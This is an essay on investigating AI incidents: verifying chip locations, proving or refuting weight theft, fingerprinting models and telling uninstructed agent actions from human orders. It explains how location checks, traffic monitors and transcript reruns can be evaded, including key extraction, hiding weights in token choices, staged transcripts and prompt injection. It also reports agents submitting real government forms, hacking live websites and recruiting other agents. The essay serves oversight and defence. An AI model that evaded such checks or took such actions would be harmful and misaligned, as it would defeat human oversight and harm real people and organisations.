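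Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which the verifier trusts particular devices instead of everything a manufacturer has made. An AI developer could publish a commitment to the list of processors in its data centres before any incident. The verifier would then reject a report signed with a key from a processor not on the list, even if the manufacturer had certified the key. The list would not stop the developer from extracting a key from one of its own processors.

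Cloud customers have trouble making such a list because they don't own the machines. The Ritual engineer writes that the attestation for a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP on Google's cloud contains no signature from Google showing that the machine is in one of its data centers. Google publishes the firmware, so anyone could load it on a compatible server elsewhere and obtain matching measurements. Microsoft's cloud does provide a signature from the operator, but the hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's own software, which then reports on the customer's software.

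Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a specific processor. Intel had not released the tools for it when the Ritual engineer wrote. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE operators have responded to the attacks by checking whether the hardware is in a secure data centre. A distance check can help expose a server in somebody's workshop, but it also relies on a signed reply, so it is only as reliable as the protection of the key.

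## Verifying where AI chips are

Distance checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a fresh random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so:

```
distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2
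```

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away through fibre, or 1,500 km at the vacuum speed. A careful verifier uses the 1,500 km limit, because the chip's owner could use a microwave link, which carries signals at almost the vacuum speed.

A chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur but is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, cannot reply to a signal from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 17 milliseconds, whatever equipment its owner buys. A reply within 5 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 750 km of the landmark, and therefore outside mainland China. The check gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. As a researcher explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials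 "can rule out that the chip is further away".

Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. If two landmarks are 1,600 km apart and each gets a reply through fibre in 10 milliseconds, the circles overlap in a lens-shaped area 400 km wide and 1,200 km long. A third landmark would usually shrink this area.

Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, since cables take detours and equipment adds delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a study of websites, allowed about 5 milliseconds for delays near the ends of a connection. In fibre, 5 milliseconds adds 500 km to the limit, so landmarks work best close to the chips they check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the method on a rented GPU, using its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The timings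 were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, so the GPU's owner could have claimed either of the other two without being detected.

### Slow replies and copied keys

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Extra delay therefore makes the chip look farther away, which makes the circles bigger. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a long delay would leave a suspiciously large area, possibly the whole globe. A smuggler can use delay to hide where a chip is, but not to prove that it is in Kuala Lumpur.

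That protection applies only if the verifier treats each response time as an upper limit on the chip's distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that instead look for the location that best fits typical network delays. These methods are more precise but easier to fool. An owner could shift the estimate by slowing replies to some landmarks more than others or by using an unusually fast private line.

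An owner could also put an ordinary computer at the declared address in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. If the key is still inside the chip, the computer has to send each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay reveals that the chip is elsewhere. If the owner has extracted the key, as researchers did with some processors in 2025, the computer can sign immediately and the chip appears to be in Kuala Lumpur. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

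The landmarks need checking too. Anyone who controls one can report false times, and honest operators make mistakes. Of the 169 measuring points that responded in the *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* test, one reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered location. Its operator had probably registered the wrong location.

### Satellites, inspectors and trackers

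Satellite positioning is more precise than network timing, but its signals often don't reach chips inside a data centre. The signals are also faint, and someone nearby can broadcast false ones to mislead a receiver about its position.

Inspectors can find chips that are switched off or disconnected, which a landmark cannot, but they can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip produce a signed proof of identity as a stronger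 test than a serial number.

They also propose that officials pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner might use AI to fake images of a compliant data centre.

Delay checks work only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so they miss diversion during shipping or storage. Hidden trackers can follow a shipment in transit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers. But a tracker only locates the box or server that contains it, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind.

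### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

A small team has shown that delay checks can work on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks from existing software. Transformer reports that they used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The Foundation, which supports mandatory checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles for such methods and calls this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That seems too optimistic near borders, because half the estimates would be off by more than 60 miles and Singapore is about a kilometre from Malaysia.

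Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, so cost is a weak reason for the company not to build the system.

Nvidia began with optional monitoring software. In December 2025 a company official said the software would use communication delays with Nvidia's servers to approximate a chip's location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia released it as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that sends data on the chips' temperature, power use, faults and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the service has no kill switch or backdoor and cannot change how the chips behave, according to Converge Digest.

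Nvidia's introduction to the released product does not mention delay measurements. It says that customers can view their chips by groups enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. It does not explain how far the service measures location itself rather than relying on what the customer reports, which an investigator would need to know. The service checks signed attestations from Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

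The software has since become part of Nvidia's answer to accusations of smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In November 2026 he defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion, by saying it had "counted every one" of Nvidia's GPUs there. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) quotes him and reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 2 December, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Huang had admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

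Two days before that report, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence so that it could verify chips' identities and locations for US government audits. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. One think tank's central estimate is that about as many were smuggled into China in 2024, although AI Frontiers gives the estimate's range as tens of thousands to a million. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

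### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on this one at the time of the report.

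The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Delay checks could meet this requirement, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also accepted periodic on-site audits, as well as certifications by US-headquartered companies that had continuous control of the chips. If the final rules are similar, an investigator who asks for a chip's location record might receive thousands of timed replies from delay checks or one signed statement from the chip's owner.

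Supporters of location checks want a cheap way to tell an understaffed export-control agency where to look. They accept that smugglers can evade the checks, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that faking the locations of many thousands of chips in a large data centre would be much harder than faking the location of one. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that timed signals were the cheapest of the main options.

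In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

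Other objections concern security and trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s US scheme for government access to encrypted communications. It also calls location methods brittle and untested at scale. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. If foreign customers share that suspicion, they may buy from Huawei instead.

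A delay check needs only a signature on a random number, so it does not require access to a customer's data or a way to switch off the chip. New firmware can still contain security flaws, and a prototype does not show that the method will work on hundreds of thousands of chips. Some trade associations wanted the method validated at global scale before any requirement, a demand that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls a "Catch-22". Nvidia has decided to impose tracking on some of its own customers, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. I think the supporters have the better case on smuggling, where a check can be useful even if some people evade it.

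### What a location record says about a claimed escape

Location checks are meant to catch chip smuggling. They can miss the theft of model weights, because a thief can run the copied weights on chips that never leave their declared address. Even a perfect location record for every AI chip in the world would have shown no sign of the July attack on Hugging Face, because no hardware moved.

A thief can also rent computing power. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A rented chip in Malaysia could pass every location check while running a stolen model. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a delay check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". That protects honest customers' privacy, but it also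 means an investigator cannot use the check to find out which model the chip is running.

Location records are more useful when the claim is about particular hardware. Suppose a critic alleges that a company secretly moved 512 registered chips abroad in March to run a model beyond the reach of regulators. If all 512 had answered nearby landmarks every hour that month, and the company had put hashes of the replies in a witnessed log, the allegation would be hard to sustain, because the critic would have to argue that somebody had copied 512 keys or corrupted the landmarks. The records would not rule out a copy of the same model running on other chips.

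To locate a running copy, an investigator would need a timed reply and an attestation of the weights, both from the same machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* provides part of such a design by using a hash to tie the landmark timings to a certificate about the GPU. A developer could add a hash of the loaded weights. If the keys were still secret, this would show that the copy was inside a certain circle at that moment. As with witnessed logs, a thief would have no reason to take part.

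Chips outside the system are a larger gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that manufacturers can build location checks into new chips, but adding them to existing chips requires finding those chips first, through owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers. Chips that have already been smuggled or hidden are the hardest to find. An early draft of the Chip Security Act also excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and smaller models can run on gaming PCs. Even if every registered chip is where it should be, a government cannot conclude that no copy of a model has escaped.

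A missing reply is also weak evidence that something is wrong. A chip stops responding if it breaks, if its owner puts it in storage, or if the data centre loses its connection. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year because of hardware faults. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers would produce about 450 replacements a year. An official could truthfully announce that hundreds of American AI chips had stopped reporting their location, even if most of them had just broken down.

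## Evidence that model weights left a company or stayed

A location check cannot show which model a chip is running, so evidence that weights left a company has to come from the company itself or from a copy found elsewhere. One authentic copy held by an unauthorized party proves that the weights left. To argue that they never left, a company needs records that cover every route they could have taken, starting on the day the weights first existed.

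### How long a copy takes to leave

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send it:

```
at 1 gigabit per second:     8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 =   8,000 seconds = 2.2 hours
at 10 megabits per second:   8,000,000,000,000 /    10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds = 9.3 days
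```

A company that caps its outgoing traffic therefore gains time to notice a theft, and its records can rule out some accusations. A link that never carried more than 10 megabits per second could send at most 36 gigabytes (GB) in eight hours, so nobody sent the whole terabyte over it in one night. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, states more generally that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack.

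In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits of this kind as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections it adopted with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on data leaving the environments that hold weights, with systems that can block unusual traffic, but does not give a rate. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, so it was not claiming they were already that low.

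### What the company's own records can show

Storage logs record which account read the weight files and when. Under Anthropic's rules, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An investigator can question both people and compare the stated reason with what the account did. But the servers that run a model also have to load its weights, so complete reads are routine. A read is suspicious if it comes from a machine that isn't supposed to run the model, or from an employee's account outside the approved period, but an intruder with stolen credentials may avoid both of these signs.

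If the company encrypts the stored weights, a thief also needs the decryption key, and the key service can log each release. This log helps investigators judge how serious a loss is, because someone who copied the encrypted files but never obtained a key cannot use them. However, a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls an approved server needs no new key. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker in this position.

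A large developer moves weights between data centres all the time, so its traffic records seldom show that less than one copy's worth of data went out. It has to reconcile the total with known transfers. Suppose the network that holds the weights sent out 40.005 TB in March. The company matches 40 TB to forty deliveries to its own data centres, each confirmed by the receiving site, and cannot explain the remaining 5 GB.

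Brown and colleagues estimate that attackers could shrink stolen weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. At the high end, a terabyte of weights would fit in 10 GB, so a careful auditor would compare the remainder with that figure. March's remainder of 5 GB is too small to hold a full copy, but two such months would be enough, because a thief could have sent half the copy in each. Outgoing traffic also needs the same check at each of the forty places that received a delivery.

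Totals of outgoing data are much less useful when a model answers customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. At full load, the cluster would send out 80 GB a second, or a terabyte every 12.5 seconds. A stolen copy of the weights would hardly change that total. Companies could tighten the limits on outgoing data by compressing answers before they leave, since ordinary text compresses much better than weights do.

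Anthropic's 2025 standard also did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or insiders who could already access systems that process weights. The most alarming claims would involve these attackers. The standard required outside partners that host its models to keep audit logs, which an investigator would need as well.

### What an outside recorder would add

All of these logs belong to the company or its partners, so the company or an intruder could have edited them. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a recorder on the links between a data centre and the outside world, so that someone else would hold evidence.

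The device would hash the contents of all traffic in and out and send only the hashes to an outside auditor, while the company stored the data. The auditor could later pick any hash and demand the matching data. The company would send the data to a secure facility, where software would check that it came from declared work without showing it to the auditor. If the company had lost the data, it could not support its denial for that traffic, though the loss alone would not prove theft.

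Neither side would have to trust the other's equipment, because passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, would give each side a copy of the relevant signals to check. The company could confirm that only hashes reached the auditor, and the auditor could confirm that the hashes matched the traffic. This avoids the main weakness of attestation in such a dispute, which is that a machine's owner may be able to extract its keys.

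Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreported 0.1% of its records, but a single theft can involve a far smaller fraction. At 80 GB a second, the cluster described above would send about 207,000 TB in a month, and 3,200 checks would have only about a 1.5% chance of hitting a stolen terabyte. The chance would rise to 37% if the claimant could name the day, and would exceed 99.9% if the whole copy left within a known hour. An accusation that doesn't specify when the theft happened is therefore hard to refute, even with an excellent recorder.

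Nobody has yet built the full device, although its designers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It would also have to be the only route by which data could leave. Even if someone checked the model's answers by recomputing them, a terabyte of data hidden in those answers could still leave in under three days in the worst case, because the check has to tolerate small numerical differences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes taps closer to the chips that would record random samples of traffic. These would reveal more about what the servers were doing, but they could not establish that nothing left between recordings.

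### Theft without network traffic, and imitation

Someone could carry a terabyte of weights out of a building on a pocket-sized drive. Anthropic lists office break-ins and the coercion of employees among the attacks it considered, and neither would necessarily appear in a traffic log. An investigator would need door records, camera footage, an inventory of drives and logs of devices attached to servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras in data centres, but mainly to stop people from moving or tampering with chips, so the cameras might not be pointed at someone plugging in a drive.

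A competitor can also query a model many times and train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. No weights leave the company, and the traffic looks like ordinary customer use. The new model may resemble the original closely enough for someone to claim that the original has escaped. To check that claim, investigators have to examine the model that was found.

### Matching a found model to a company's weights

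If the hash of a found file equals one that the company committed to earlier, the file is a copy of those weights. This is the most reliable kind of match, but it is also the easiest to prevent, since a thief only has to change one number in the file. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the file did not come from the company.

In January 2024, a model called Miqu-70B appeared on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat, users speculated that the French AI company Mistral had leaked it deliberately, or that an employee or customer had. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model (Dataconomy, 2024). The copy was watermarked. It was also quantised, meaning that it stored each number less precisely to save space. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, whose weights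 Meta had released publicly.

Perfect traffic logs at Mistral would not have revealed this leak, because Mistral had given the customer access on purpose. The hash of the original weights would not have matched the quantised file either, although Mistral could have kept a hash of the version it distributed. Mistral's admission confirmed the leak, and it was credible because Mistral had little to gain from it. A company deserves much less trust when it claims that a rival's successful model was stolen from it.

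Statistical fingerprints can identify an altered copy of a model. A neural network's layers contain thousands of units, which can be reordered along with their connections without changing the model's answers. Two models trained from different random starting points have their units in unrelated orders, whereas a copy normally keeps the original's order even after more training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least that strong if the models had been trained independently.

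The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed from 21 models with the same design. One of the related models had received 750 billion tokens of further training. Comparing the leaked Miqu model with Llama 2 gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two unrelated models gave 0.54 and 0.57. The result confirmed Mensch's account of Miqu's ancestry, but it could not have shown that Miqu was Mistral's, since anyone could have built on Llama 2. Investigators would have needed to compare Miqu with Mistral's own weights to show that.

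A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that first works out the new order. Unlike the first, it doesn't guarantee an exact error rate, but it separated the same related and unrelated pairs and still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Both tests treat a model distilled from another's answers as independent, because its training began from different random numbers. A strong match is therefore evidence of copied weights, not distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes detecting distillation by marking a model's answers with a statistical pattern and testing whether a suspect model has learned it.

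### False matches

Other fingerprints are less reliable. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested REEF, which compares models' internal activity as they read the same text and treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. Among 14 models, all 84 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5, with an average of 0.718. Related pairs averaged 0.843, but the two groups' scores overlapped. Even after Tang and colleagues corrected a bias in the score, one Qwen model scored as more similar to a Qwen model of a different generation than to its own chat version.

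They propose a replacement that follows how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, and report that it separates related from unrelated models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports clear separation using the weights alone, including after quantisation and pruning (removing parts of a model). These results are encouraging, but a method with no false matches in 100 independent comparisons could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, comparing a secret model with 1,000 public ones might produce 30 false matches.

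A correct match can also mislead. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes models that share a trained base from models that only belong to the same series, such as a company's small and large versions. Three older methods recognised a shared base but could not reliably tell models that only shared a series from unrelated models. If a company has published one model and kept a more heavily trained version secret, a copy of the public version may strongly match the secret one. An investigator should compare the suspect model with both versions.

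A dishonest claimant can fake a match under some methods. In *SELF* (2025), carefully chosen inputs raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A neutral examiner should therefore choose the inputs, or use a method that needs none. Missing data can also bias the result. *modelDNA* (2026), which combines several fingerprints into one probability, replaces any measurement it cannot make with the average for unrelated models. The paper treats this as neutral, but it favours a finding of "unrelated" and so protects better against false alarms than against false denials.

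All of this is harder if the suspected copy runs on someone else's server and investigators can only query it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives both models the same random prompts and tests whether their next tokens match more often than the company's model matches unrelated models built for similar work. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order of a model's training data. This method gives exact p-values, but it can need a large amount of text from the suspect model, and outsiders can verify the result only if the company discloses part of its training order.

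A watermark can identify which copy of a model leaked if the company puts a different one in each copy, whereas even a perfect fingerprint cannot. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in a small model's weights and recovered it without error after further training. A message of that length can record when and where a copy was made. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the message.

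### What each side should produce

Someone who claims that weights escaped should be asked for:

- the copy itself, or supervised access to the server that runs it
- an account of where and when they obtained it, with a hash that an outside service timestamped at that point
- a fingerprint comparison by a neutral examiner, including results for unrelated models and for the company's public models
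- reasons to exclude an authorised copy, an open release and imitation
- if they have no copy, the dates, the route and the approximate amount of data, with the records or witnesses behind each

A company that denies the claim should produce:

- a list of every place that has held the weights, including cloud partners and customers
- hashes of the weights and of each distributed version, committed to before the accusation
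- access approvals and key releases, checked against the list of machines meant to run the model
- traffic totals for every outgoing link over the whole period, with the unexplained remainder compared with the smallest useful copy
- the bandwidth limits in force and every change or exception to them
- records of drives, visitors and maintenance work
- an outside recorder's hashes, if one existed, and the data behind those that the auditor selects
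- the original weights, for a neutral examiner to compare with any suspected copy
- a list of the periods and routes for which it has no records

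## Evidence that a system acted without human instruction

An investigator may know which model acted and still not know whether a person told it to. In the visa-form case, Anthropic says nobody told the model to switch from the practice form to the real State Department website. According to Hoefer, Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and the department processed none of the applications. If the department had found the applications first and Anthropic had known nothing about them, the department would have had the forms, the submission times and some network addresses, and four explanations would have fit that evidence.

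The model may have switched to the real site without instruction. An employee may have sent it there, on purpose or by pasting the wrong address. An intruder may have planted text that redirected it. Or somebody may have filled in the forms by hand and faked a transcript showing a model doing it.

| Explanation | Records that separate it from the others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model did it uninstructed | The complete input: system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), task, and every message and page the model read | One missing message could contain the order |
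| An employee or user told it to | Launch records, logins, messages sent to the running agent | Shared or stolen accounts |
| An intruder steered it | Saved copies of the pages, emails and files that the agent read; logins from outside | The attacker may have removed the text before anyone saved it |
| Somebody made up the transcript | A rerun of the recorded inputs; counterparty records; hashes published earlier | A forger with access to the model can stage a real run |

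Anthropic's account would be convincing if the task specified the practice copy, the browser log showed that page failing to load, no human message arrived before the model opened the real site, and the department's submission times matched the transcript. The records for the first three conditions belong to Anthropic, so the department's times are the only outside check.

### Orders, goals and planted text

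An instruction can be so broad that it is hard to call the resulting action uninstructed. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the model behind the false Philadelphia police tip, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been told to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Nobody asked it to claim knowledge of a murder, but it was foreseeable that a model told to try things on random live websites would submit some forms.

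A person can also set a goal and leave everything else to the software. In November 2026 an agent sent the AI search company Perplexity about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes while looking for cloud credentials. Perplexity could not establish from its own logs whether anyone was directing the agent, but the attacker had left more than 10,000 files publicly accessible on its server. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that these files showed the operation ran on Cairn, an open-source framework in which a human operator sets the goal and the system assigns work to agents. In one campaign a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours. The agent worked with little supervision, but a person had started the attack.

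Outsiders can sometimes work out an agent's task from third-party logs. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined public records from a service that scans web addresses, which agents had used to get around limits on their internet access. They found attempts to hack three public data providers by agents that seemed to be doing ordinary data retrieval. Shared targets, tactics and timing linked two of the three to agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, used the same data and a wiki's access logs. Of 54 cloud addresses behind edits and searches related to the UN site, 45 were also behind edits in the confirmed OpenAI activity. This is good evidence of whose agents they were but weaker evidence of what OpenAI had asked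 for, because an agent told to "get the figures by any means" would have left much the same traces.

Prompt injection is the hardest cause to rule out after the event. The Hacker News' *Google adds multi-layered defenses* (2025) quotes Google's security team as saying that the planted text can be in an email, a document or a calendar invite. An investigator needs an exact copy of the material the agent received, not just a link to it, because the attacker can edit the page later.

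Another agent may also have planted the text. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, inviting other agents to work on the same challenge. Other agents later found the messages and followed the instructions. It is unclear whether a fellow test agent counts as an "adversarial source" under the US guidance. No person started the chain, so it seems fairer to call the whole episode uninstructed. An investigator with only a later agent's transcript would see it following instructions from an unknown source.

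An automated alarm does not prove that a system acted without human instruction either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a tool that reviews agents' reasoning and actions, warns that a flag does not establish that an agent acted contrary to instructions. Newspapers that obtain a list of such flags should not report it as a list of rogue actions.

### Rerunning the recorded inputs

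Rerunning the model can test whether somebody made up a transcript. A model generates text one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and sampling software picks one using random numbers determined by a starting number called the seed. Someone with the weights, the recorded input, the sampling settings and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and check whether it produces the recorded output.

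It often does not come out exactly, even when the record is honest, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010
```

AI chips do vast numbers of additions and round the results, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. That order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and all the text after that point may change too.

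In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same request. They sent a large Qwen model one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the new software took about 60% longer than ordinary software. To reproduce an output this way after an incident, investigators would need the same kind of chip, and the AI developer would have to have been using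 such software beforehand.

Investigators can also check a transcript without reproducing it exactly. At each position, they give the model the recorded text up to that point and compare its next token with the recorded one, so an early mismatch does not affect later comparisons. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DiFR*, using a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, less than a page of English, they could distinguish almost perfectly between a model running normally and the same model with its weights compressed to four bits each. A transcript forged by hand would probably match much less closely than the compressed model's output. If nobody saved the seed, investigators can check only whether each token was a plausible choice, which gives a forger much more freedom.

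Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used the same idea against theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In their scenario, an attacker who controls a company's server hides the model's weights in its ordinary answers. When two tokens are about equally likely, the attacker can choose one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1 without readers noticing. A machine outside the attacker's control reruns answers with the recorded seed and estimates how likely harmless rounding is to have produced each token. The attacker can then hide data undetected only where rounding might have changed the choice.

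The tests used open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so stealing the weights this way would take more than 200 times as long. That is a strong result, but leading companies' models are likely to be much larger, and the worst case calculated by Cankaya and colleagues shows that a busy enough data centre can leak a lot of data even at a low leakage rate.

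### What a matching rerun leaves open

If rerunning a model on the recorded input reproduces the recorded output, then the model's weights could have produced that output. The rerun cannot show who wrote the input, because the model receives the same tokens whether an employee, a customer or an intruder typed them. Attestation cannot show this either, so investigators need login and launch records to identify the person.

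Recomputation makes it harder to delete an instruction from a transcript afterwards. If a company removed the line "use the real site if the practice one fails", the model's scores would probably change, and some of the recorded tokens would no longer match its output. The company would have to stage a new run without the line and hope the model did the same thing again.

Staging is the more serious problem. A rerun doesn't check the results of tool calls, so a forger can invent them. Someone could type "connected to State Department server" in place of a real result and let a real model respond. Every token the model wrote would pass the test, although no connection had taken place. Only the counterparty's logs could expose this.

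A forger can also choose among real runs. If a model threatens its operator once in 1,000 runs, someone who tries 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one threat. They can then publish that transcript with its seed, and anyone who reruns it will get the same result. To judge the transcript, investigators would need to know about the other runs, which is another reason to keep a log that commits to every run as it starts.

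Investigators learn more from reruns when they change the input. Suppose a model attacks a real website in 30 of 100 reruns with a certain sentence in its instructions and in 2 of 100 without it. The sentence was probably an important cause, whoever wrote it. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began" in the AISI incident, even after telling the model it was dealing with real human developers. AISI ran the original test, so Anthropic presumably learned this from reruns. The finding weakens the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought everything was simulated.

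All of this requires the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run the check on an open-weight model, but if the weights are secret, the developer has to run it or give a neutral examiner access to them.

### Chain of thought as evidence of motive

In the Hugging Face case, the agents' chains of thought showed a motive that the victim's logs could not. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website in a separate test by the security firm Irregular, and that OpenAI says the model believed the site was part of the simulation. OpenAI's evidence for that belief has to come largely from what the model wrote. AISI was more cautious about its own incident and said it could not tell whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world.

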